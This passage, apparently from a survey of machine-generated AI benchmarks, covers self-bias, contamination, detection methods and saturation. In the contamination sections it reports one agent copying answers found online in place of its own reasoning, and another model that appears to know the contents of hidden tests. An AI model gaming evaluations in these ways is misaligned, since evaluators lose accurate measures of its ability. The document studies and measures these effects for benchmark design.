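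Over three subjects and two generation methods, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. This took about 30% more tokens. Reviewing the other generators' answers raised the accuracy of the answer keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini, so a test with almost no measurable self-bias can still have about one wrong key in nine.

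### When the author also marks the answers

Some generated tests have no answer key, and the model that wrote the questions also judges the replies. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this arrangement at Google and ETH Zurich, mainly in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the author of each text scored the translations. These are the average ranks that resulted, where lower is better:

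| Model | Ranked by Gemini | Ranked by GPT | Ranked by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. The team defines self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other models give it, so a negative number means the model favors itself. Claude gave itself a rank of 1.12 and the other models gave it an average of 1.67, so its bias is −0.55. This formula doesn't need a human-written test, but it assumes that the other two models are right on average.

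The team then had the models write the texts but used MetricX, a separate program for assessing translations, for the marking. The bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude, compared with −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55 when the models did both jobs. Xu's team concludes that the biases from writing and marking compound. This fits Claude's results better than GPT's, because GPT's bias was stronger (−0.44) when it only marked translations of human-written texts than when it did both jobs.

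The bias from writing seems to come partly from repetitive text. In the low-resource languages, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated short sequences of words at least ten times, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did. The bias from writing was weaker for each model's 50 most varied texts than for its 50 least varied: −0.17 rather than −0.24 for Gemini, −0.20 rather than −0.30 for GPT, and slightly positive rather than −0.21 for Claude.

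Expert questions are usually in languages that the models write well, where the bias may be smaller. In translation from English, no model's bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. For English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot replies, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but −0.21 for GPT, about the same as for prompts in Bemba. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the bias for the English prompts as near zero in general.

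*BenchBench* found only modest effects when models from the same company wrote and answered the questions. On the English computer science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on questions written by a GPT model than on the others, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on Claude's questions. Such gaps can arise because some generators write harder questions. The answering models as a whole scored about three points lower on Claude's questions than on the rest, which explains part of Claude's gap. A rough correction for difficulty leaves GPT and Qwen with an advantage of about one point on their own questions, and Gemini with a disadvantage of about one point.

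The two studies differ in how they mark answers. In *BenchBench*, software compares most answers with a key, so an author's taste has little influence on the score. Most multiple-choice and mathematics benchmarks work this way, and their main risk is the repeated mistakes that Yuan's team found. Benchmarks that ask for proofs or long professional answers are closer to the translation study, and their makers should at least use a judge from another company. In *LemmaBench*, where models marked proofs, two of the three judges ranked their own proofs first.

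Human marking can correct a biased judge, but the judge may then save little labour. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) discusses statistical methods that estimate a judge's bias from a small sample of human marks. Hardt writes that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method is no better than doubling the number of human marks. In that case, 200 answers marked by specialists, combined with the judge's marks, would be worth at most 400 marked by specialists alone.

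### What agreement with an older ranking shows

Makers of generated benchmarks often cite agreement with an established ranking as evidence of quality, as *YourBench* does with MMLU. Hardt's essay gives some support for comparing rankings instead of scores. In image recognition, models' scores changed from one dataset to another, but their order mostly stayed the same. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, to be as different as possible from the standard ImageNet, trained the main models on it from scratch, and found the same ranking.

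According to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), Hardt believes that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. One problem he describes in his essay is that developers train their models on different material, so a weaker model can rank higher because its training happened to resemble the test more closely.

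Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that benchmarks often rank models differently even when they are meant to test similar skills. They also found that the rankings agree more when every model gets the same training for a benchmark before being tested on it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports the same pattern for the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA, using a form of practice that needs no separate training data.

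These results make it hard to interpret a generated test that ranks models differently from an older one. Its questions may be faulty, or some models may have had more practice for the older test. Giving all the models equal training could help tell these explanations apart, but the ranking would then reflect how well models could do after practice. Someone choosing a model to use as it is may care more about the original ranking.

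Agreement with an older test's ranking is ambiguous too. It can arise because the models differ widely in ability, as in the *YourBench* comparison, or because the generator copies the older test's topics and style. For some comparisons, *BenchBench* takes the reference ranking from the combined results of the generated tests. A high tau there would show that the generators write similar tests, which could all share a weakness.

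A generated benchmark's agreement with a human-written test is better judged against how closely two human-written tests agree with each other. *SHELF* (2026) makes this comparison for a synthetic benchmark that tests embedding models on bibliographic tasks. Two benchmarks made from real library data ranked 24 such models with a correlation of 0.958. In an earlier comparison with fewer models, the synthetic benchmark's correlations with the two were 0.877 and 0.777. The synthetic ranking was therefore useful but probably not a full substitute for one from real data. *SHELF* also set its threshold for agreement, a correlation of at least 0.6, before running three of its four versions of the task, so those results could not have influenced the threshold.

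Hardt points out another problem with benchmarks that combine rankings from several subjects. Suppose A beats B in law and B beats A in medicine, so they tie on average rank. If a new model C comes between A and B in law and last in medicine, A's average rank is 1.5 and B's is 2. A now leads, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed. A generated benchmark that covers many subjects can avoid this problem by averaging scores instead of ranks.

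Perfect agreement with existing benchmarks isn't desirable if a new benchmark is supposed to measure something new. A proof-writing test that ranked models exactly as a multiple-choice test does would add little to the comparison, except perhaps fresh questions. Agreement is most useful as a rough check for serious faults. For example, if a generated mathematics test ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-5.2, its maker should suspect a fault in the test.

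### Whether a test measures the expertise in its title

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers define the ability first, measure only that ability, choose a representative set of questions, and then justify the claim that the score reflects it. High discrimination is not enough to justify that claim, because it shows only that results on one item agree with results on the rest of the test. If every question in a benchmark were like the one about the hummingbird's tendons, all the items could have high discrimination, because a model that has memorized one obscure fact is more likely to have memorized others. A good reasoning question might have low discrimination in that benchmark, and an automatic filter could remove it.

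*BenchBench* shows that a generated test can differ greatly from its source. One of its sources is MedXpertQA, which its creators describe as a test of expert-level medical reasoning. But the instructions to generators ask for questions that a solver can answer from standard knowledge, and they describe the hardest level as taking about 90 to 120 seconds. The models tested had to answer without showing any reasoning, and on one medical set with images they averaged between 77% and 89%, depending on the generator. Those questions may still be useful for comparing small models, but deriving them from an expert benchmark doesn't make them a test of expert reasoning.

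How much evidence a benchmark needs depends on its use. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a model is ready for a real setting. A developer could use a generated set of actuarial questions to see whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. But an insurer that wants the model to set reserves would need to know how well the scores predict mistakes in that work, and neither discrimination nor rank agreement measures this.

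A more direct way to test whether questions require expertise is to compare specialists with skilled outsiders, as GPQA did. If outsiders with web access do nearly as well as specialists, the questions don't require much expertise, even if many models fail them. If neither group can answer a question, it may be ill-posed or have a wrong answer key. If two specialists and three outsiders each attempted a sample of 100 generated items, and spent 24 minutes per item as FLAME's experts did, they would need 200 hours in total.

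## Contamination of generated questions

A language model can't have memorised a question first written after its training ended. This gives generated benchmarks some protection against contamination, but only against one of the four ways a model can get an answer without working it out.

In the simplest form of contamination, the question itself enters the training data. HumanEval, an older set of programming problems, includes one about counting mangoes in a basket of fruit, and its text misspells "example" as "examble". According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base can write out this problem from memory, including the misspelling. A newly written question is safe from this until somebody publishes it. Rewording an old question gives less protection, because a model can learn to connect a question's meaning with its answer.

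A newly generated question can also come from a paper that the tested model was trained on. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) includes a question generated from a 2024 paper on random processes. The task is to find how soon a sequence of numbers that never changes direction and stays between two limits must have a stretch of a given length in which it barely moves. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1, and a ten-step stretch barely moves if it changes by less than 0.3. The sequence can move by 2 in total, so at most six consecutive stretches can each move by 0.3 or more, and a stretch that barely moves must begin by step 60. A solver can work this out, but a model trained on the paper may instead remember the general formula.

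Developers also train models on questions written by other models, generated with much the same methods that benchmark makers use. Such data can contain a question that sets the same task as a test question. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a different program for the same task in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model.

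Finally, a model with web access can find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent Tongyi Deep Research, while working on a question from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, found the answer on the study site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and gave that answer. Rewording a question makes an exact match harder to find, but its source is still online.

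### Items that models can recite

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, measures the leakage of whole test items in base models, which have been pre-trained to continue text but not yet post-trained to follow instructions and solve problems. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. A base model often then produces another question in the same format. The study counts a test item as leaked if the model writes out the item's question, options and answer word for word and the item was not in the prompt.

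The study covers four base models and 20 benchmarks. These are some of the leakage rates, with the average scores below them:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
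| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when its leaked items count as wrong. This adjustment is severe because a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorised. On GSM8K, the scores imply that ERNIE solved 92% of the problems it had recited and 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the figures are 99% and 97%. Either ERNIE can answer most of these questions without having memorised them, or it has memorised many more than it recited. The adjusted score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do.

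The evidence from post-training is less direct. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to complete on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules while working that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When prompted to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro listed such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so on 6. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A musician could guess plausible ranges but would be unlikely to match all four.

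The researchers also compared results on 89 familiar programming tasks with results on altered versions. K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, so these drops are weaker evidence of leakage. The title's claim that leakage is accelerating rests mainly on comparing K3.1 Pro with K3, since the study doesn't test earlier versions of the four base models.

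All these benchmarks have been public long enough for developers to train on them. A generated benchmark faces the same risk after release, but its maker can replace it more easily. Islam and colleagues tested FLAME, their benchmark generated from textbooks, for leaked items. They showed a model a multiple-choice question and only the options before one of the wrong ones, then asked it to guess the next option. A model that reproduces that option may have seen the item, because the exact content of a wrong option is usually hard to deduce. The test used only items with numerical or very short options.

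Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all correctly guessed far fewer options in FLAME's three subjects than in three older benchmarks: the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro and the finance benchmarks xFinBench and BizBench. This was almost certain to happen because FLAME's questions were new, and it doesn't show whether the models had trained on the textbooks. Leakage also doesn't explain every correct guess. Islam and colleagues attribute the few correct guesses on FLAME to patterns in the options, and the older benchmarks may contain more such patterns.

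### Before and after the training cutoff

Testers often treat a drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff as a sign of contamination, and EternalMath looked for such a drop. Zhang, Dev and colleagues examined whether this method works for generated questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from the theorems, and GPT-4.1 removed trivial ones and duplicates. Human reviewers then rejected 47 of 1,690 questions, leaving 1,643.

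The team tested four pairs of models. The models in each pair came from the same developer but had different cutoffs, such as October 2023 and July 2024 for two versions of DeepSeek-R1. Comparing them helps separate two explanations for a drop in accuracy. If the questions become harder at some date, both models should do worse from then on, but if a model's accuracy depends on memorized material, it should drop at that model's own cutoff.

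Accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. All eight models scored higher in physics, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. Their average gain there was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of only about 0.8 in mathematics. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the results as independent although the models answered the same questions. The later questions may have been slightly easier, as the team suggests, and that could have hidden a small drop caused by contamination.

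Questions that kept the wording of the same papers gave a different result. The team blanked out five terms in each of 400 abstracts and asked three models to fill them in. All three did worse on papers from after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With 2,000 blanks per model, each of these differences could be due to chance. But in a similar test with papers from RealMath, three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

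GPT-4 and GPT-4o are known to do worse on LiveCodeBench's programming contest problems when these were published after the models' cutoffs. When o4-mini rewrote 400 of the problem statements without changing the solutions, this drop was also no longer clear. Rewriting had less effect on questions about news events, where it reduced GPT-4o mini's drop only from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

In a smaller experiment, the team chose 40 papers from Olmo 2's public training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. The model evidently relies much less on memory of a single document when answering generated questions, although 40 papers is a small sample.

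A drop after the cutoff is therefore reason to suspect that a model has memorized the original wording. But as Zhang, Dev and colleagues themselves stress, the absence of a drop isn't evidence that a generated benchmark is clean. The new wording may have kept the model from using what it memorized, or the model may have an advantage that doesn't depend on the source's date, such as training on similar questions. A method learned from those questions works equally well on theorems from before and after the cutoff.

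### Training on similar questions

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data for examples that teach a model to solve a particular test item. They used embeddings to find similar texts and a language model to judge whether the tasks were the same. Every problem in MBPP had at least one match, as did 76% of the problems they checked from the contest site CodeForces.

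Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for shared strings of text. None of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of the matches. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that such searches can also miss fragments of solutions, online discussions and answers that another model has rewritten.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a software-generated benchmark of reasoning stories. They wrote four variants of each of 125 items and trained three models on these 500 variants mixed with 9,500 ordinary training examples. On the other 125 items, which had no variants in the training data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than copies trained without the variants. A developer with a similar generator could therefore raise a model's score on a private benchmark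 without seeing any of its questions.

The effect may be smaller for expert-level questions. The team chose four variants per item based on how often it had found matches for MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. It found no matches for MuSR in the Olmo data, and fewer matches for harder CodeForces problems than for easier ones. Variants of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, didn't improve scores. But the match rates come from data that developers had not designed to match a test. A pipeline like EternalMath's could generate thousands of close variants from a research-level template.

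### Finding the answer during the test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined the web searches of Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams, the agent opened a page that gave away the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. It answered 95% of these correctly. It answered 84% correctly when its search had listed a benchmark-related site but it had read neither the question nor the answer there. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, the leaked answers added about 2.5 percentage points to its total MedMCQA score.

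The paper's main estimate is that contamination inflated the agent's score by up to 4 points on 149 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate seems to come from comparing the agent's total score with its score on questions where it found no benchmark-related site, and those questions may have been harder. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score.

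Finding answers online doesn't always raise a model's score by much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The same access could make a large difference on a harder test.

Another agent, Valyu Deep Research, seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, rather than the general web. It found no answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. This is a particular risk for source-grounded generation, because a search can find the paper behind a question even if nobody has published the question itself.

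### Why detection is weak on reasoning models

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains that each way of detecting contamination needs something that testers often lack. Searching for overlap requires the training data, which most developers keep private. Likelihood tests, which check whether a model gives a text an unusually high probability, require access to the model's probabilities. A canary string is a unique code that the benchmark maker has to put in the benchmark's files before release. A model that reproduces the code has probably trained on a file containing it.

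Other tests, like option guessing, need only the model's replies. Evidence from a single item is noisy, so many methods combine weak signals from a whole benchmark, according to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026). Braun tried to detect contamination from a model's internal activity and found no sign of it, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

Most of these methods rely on differences in a model's responses to familiar and unfamiliar text. Reasoning makes those differences smaller, because a capable model can also work out answers to questions it has never seen. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tests based only on a model's replies flagged unfamiliar passages about as often as passages from the training data, especially with newer models.

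In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how further training hides evidence of contamination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model, then tried ten detection methods. The detection rates below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a question from the training half higher than one from the other half, so 50% is no better than guessing.

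| Training | Best method | Simple likelihood test | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 89% | 75% | 47.2% |
| Contaminated, then reinforcement learning on clean questions | 80% | 61% | 45.6% |
| Contaminated, then reinforcement learning that included the benchmark questions | 75% | 59% | 45.0% |
| Clean, then reinforcement learning on clean questions | – | – | 40.5% |

Reinforcement learning, a standard part of training reasoning models, rewards a model for correct answers. Here it hid much of the evidence of contamination, but the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than a clean model with the same later training. The researchers trace the loss of evidence to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. Without clipping, the likelihood test's AUROC fell only from 75% to 73%.

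Contamination was even harder to detect in models that could already reason. A final round of training on benchmark questions raised the average scores of four such models by 3 to 12 points, but most detection methods did little better than chance. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark. This fits the MuSR experiment, where training on variants of some items improved scores on the rest. If training improves results on both halves, a method that compares them will find little difference.

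One improvement, from Lan, Cao and colleagues' *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), is to make a model answer immediately, without reasoning, and compare its accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded copies that use different numbers. For example, one original question is about a stack of books 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and a copy might use 15 inches and 70 pages. If the model gives correct instant answers to many more of the originals than the copies, it has probably memorised the originals.

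Lan and colleagues report that this works even if a developer paraphrased the questions before training on them. Paraphrasing defeats older methods. On one model, an earlier likelihood-based score was 0.73 for MATH in its original wording but only 0.19 for a paraphrased version. Their method needs questions containing numbers that can be changed, and a benchmark generated from templates could supply the altered copies with almost no extra work.

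Contamination can also happen during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test for this based on how narrow a model's range of answers becomes, and reports AUROC improvements of up to 30% over earlier methods.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, have a model predict words in a document with and without related documents in its context. The related documents usually improve predictions of unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt predictions of memorised text. By checking only 16 positions per document, they distinguished datasets that 11 open base models had trained on from other datasets with an average AUROC of 95%. Post-training made little difference for most of the models they checked. But these models are mostly old and small, and their post-training consisted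 of imitation and preference training rather than the kind of reinforcement learning that hid contamination from the other methods. Lau and colleagues call their results on closed frontier models mainly exploratory.

### Which defences work against which route

Since detection is unreliable, benchmark makers have more reason to prevent contamination. Four common defences protect against different things:

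| Defence | Item in training data | Source in training data | Similar questions in training data | Answer found during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources newer than the cutoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fresh parameters for each test | Against recalling the answer, but not the method | No | No | Hides the answer, but not the formula |
| Private items | Yes, unless they leak | No | No | Hides the item, but not its source |
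| No internet access | No | No | No | Yes |

Newer sources protect a benchmark from contamination only if the model being tested finished training before the sources appeared, so the benchmark's maker has to keep replacing the questions and needs to know each model's actual training cutoff. A new paper can also contain a result that follows from much older mathematics, as Ebrahimi's formula for the Cayley graph does.

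**Fresh parameters** stop a model from answering with a memorized number, but a model that has learned the formula can apply it to any values. They offer more protection if changing them also changes the solution method, though the code that calculates the answer then can't rely on one fixed formula.

Private questions stay out of public training data. The company that runs a model can still keep the questions a tester submits, unless the tester runs the model independently or has an agreement that prevents this. Developers can also train on similar questions, and private test sets have saturated about as fast as public ones.

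Testing research agents offline prevents them from looking up the answers, but searching is part of what they are supposed to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents and publishing the agents' search records. The maker of a source-grounded benchmark would also have to remove the source papers from that collection, and any others that state the same results.

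If the questions are private, drawn from recent sources and tested offline, contamination can come only from similar training data. To check for its effects, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest testing models on a second benchmark in the same field. If a model improves on one benchmark but not the other, it may have learned the style of the questions rather than the subject. For a generated benchmark, the second set should come from a different generator with its own sources and templates, because two sets from the same pipeline would share patterns a model could have learned.

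## Saturation, and how generated benchmarks are kept hard

Even a benchmark free of contamination can't rank the best models once they answer nearly all of its questions. Makers of generated benchmarks hope to write new questions as fast as models improve. This works only if the generator can still establish correct answers to questions that current models can't solve.

### Which benchmarks last longer

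Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, such as age, size and who wrote the questions. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. They call it stagnated if the top scores are indistinguishable but low, because better models' scores may spread out again.

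To measure saturation, they compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference.

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The team treats values of 0.7 or more as high. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

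The index doesn't separate saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models tied at 30% would count as saturated. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the index also replaces the number of questions with its square root when calculating the standard error. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the gap is about six standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. But when the formula uses 100 questions instead of 10,000, the gap is only 0.6 standard errors and the index is 0.70, which counts as high saturation. Using the full number of questions moved 82% of the benchmarks into a different category but mostly preserved their order. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends heavily on the use of the square root.

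Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. In a regression that included all the properties, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Larger benchmarks had lower saturation indices, but the index is calculated partly from the number of questions, which accounts for some of that relationship.

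Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether it has an effect. If two of the four were saturated, the true share of saturated benchmarks among private ones could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give two examples that had lasted well: ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models did worse than people. But this is little evidence against machine-made benchmarks, because the comparison is largely with crowdsourced benchmarks, which were older. Fully synthetic benchmarks also had low saturation, though most were too recent for anyone to know how long they will last. The study also can't show whether the experts' skill made the difference, since people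 hire experts when they want hard questions, and a test that starts out harder should last longer whoever writes it.

A benchmark that has stayed difficult for years can still saturate quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series as the puzzles that had stayed difficult.

### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

Most of the people who wrote Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the privately held benchmark whose answers a program can check, were professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a Chinese news report, each spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem. At three weeks each, the original 50 problems would have taken one mathematician about three years.

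When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. All the models together had solved three problems, partly by relying on assumptions that were correct but that they hadn't justified. Epoch AI wrote that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. By September 2026, models had solved every one of them at least once. These are some of the scores in between:

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
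|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | 1 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% |

The GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.4 Pro score from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in version 1, but that access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's result, because the model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI.

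The last unsolved problem was by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. He said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

The problems also changed during this period. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the marking code for one problem had rejected correct answers and that the statement of another contained an error. OpenAI's testing then found more mistakes than expected, so Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. In June, Epoch AI released the revised set, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It had corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of which are public.

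These repairs could account for much of the jump between the two versions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 of 48 problems. If none of the 19 problems that Epoch AI later repaired or removed could be answered correctly, it solved 18 of about 30 sound problems, or 60%. About half of the rise from 38% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% would then be due to better questions rather than better models. This is an upper estimate, because some of the errors may not have affected the answers.

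Version 2 also has too few problems to rank the leading models. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems and Claude Fable 5's to 37. Chance could easily produce a difference of three problems.

### Renewing the questions

The most obvious way to renew a benchmark is to use newer sources. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) takes 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. A coding agent wrote programs to convert the published exam papers, and a person compared every question with the original page. This took about 12 hours, or just over two minutes per question. It was quick because the examiners had already written the questions and answer keys.

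All six exams took place after the reported training cutoffs of the 12 models tested, but Claude Fable 5 still scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%. Newer questions prevent a model from recalling the answers, but they aren't necessarily harder. A professional exam is meant to keep roughly the same standard from year to year, so a model that does well on one edition will probably do well on the next. The test still separates these models from the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 83.4%. Claude scored 79.4% on the tax accountants' exam, which consists of essays and long calculations, so there is also room for improvement there.

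With templates, a benchmark maker can also choose larger parameters, which can rule out brute force but don't keep making a question harder. In the earlier question of how many whole numbers *n* make 7^*n* − *n* a multiple of 25, a program can test every value up to 1,000 and find the 40 solutions. If *n* goes up to 10^30, no program can test every value, and the solver has to notice that the pattern repeats every 100 numbers. Raising the limit to 10^60 makes the question almost no harder, because anyone who has found the pattern can do the extra multiplication. The generator's code also needs an efficient method for calculating the answer key, and a model that finds the same method can solve the question at any size.

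Another option is to regenerate the benchmark against current models, keeping only new questions that they fail. This becomes more expensive as models improve. Suppose 1% of the generator's answer keys are wrong, models fail every question with a wrong key, and the benchmark maker wants 1,000 sound questions that models also fail. The costs below use FLAME's figures of 28 cents to write a question and 24 minutes for an expert to check one:

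| Sound questions that models solve | Questions to write | Cost of writing | Wrong keys among those kept | Time to check those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,020 | $570 | 20 of 1,020 | 410 hours |
| 99% | 101,000 | $28,000 | 1,010 of 2,010 | 800 hours |

Writing the questions costs fifty times as much, but may still be affordable. The larger problem is that half of the selected questions now have wrong answer keys, so experts must check the benchmark before anyone can use it.

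Stronger critics can help find wrong answer keys. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, they can also catch wrong answers that earlier critics accepted, which may reveal differences between models that seemed equally good. But stronger critics don't make sound questions harder, so they can't distinguish between top models that have answered every question correctly.

All four methods are limited by the generator's need for a reliable answer to each question. If it gets the answer by solving the question, an equally capable model can usually solve it too. For example, if a generator attempts each question 20 times and accepts only answers that come up at least 12 times, a tested model of the same ability will get most of the accepted questions right at least about 60% of the time. The generator therefore can't build a reliable test this way that such a model mostly fails.

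A generator can write harder questions if it has information the solver lacks. It may have a paper containing the answer, or it may set a factoring puzzle, like those in *The Token Games*, using factors it chose. But a paper gives no advantage once models can derive its results themselves, and factoring puzzles test only a narrow range of skills.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Renewing a benchmark also means that its new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Under the logistic rating model used in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a model of ability β answers a question of difficulty θ correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(β − θ)). A model of ability 1 therefore scores 73% on questions of difficulty 0, but the same model scores 27% on questions of difficulty 2. A better model, with ability 2, would score 50% on the harder questions and could look worse than the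 first model did on the easier ones.

The simplest solution is to run the old models on the new version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends this idea to many benchmarks, using models tested on several of them to place all the scores on one scale. A single scale works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests this may be because models share some underlying general ability, or because companies work on every subject at once.

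If the old models are no longer available, a benchmark maker can link the versions with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both. Suppose all the questions in version 1 have difficulty 0, and version 2 keeps 50 of them as anchors. A new model answers 88% of the anchors and 50% of the new questions. Rearranging the formula gives

β = θ + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of correct answers. The model's ability is therefore ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, and since it answers half of the new questions, their difficulty is also 2. An older model that scored 73% on version 1 would have scored about 27% on version 2.

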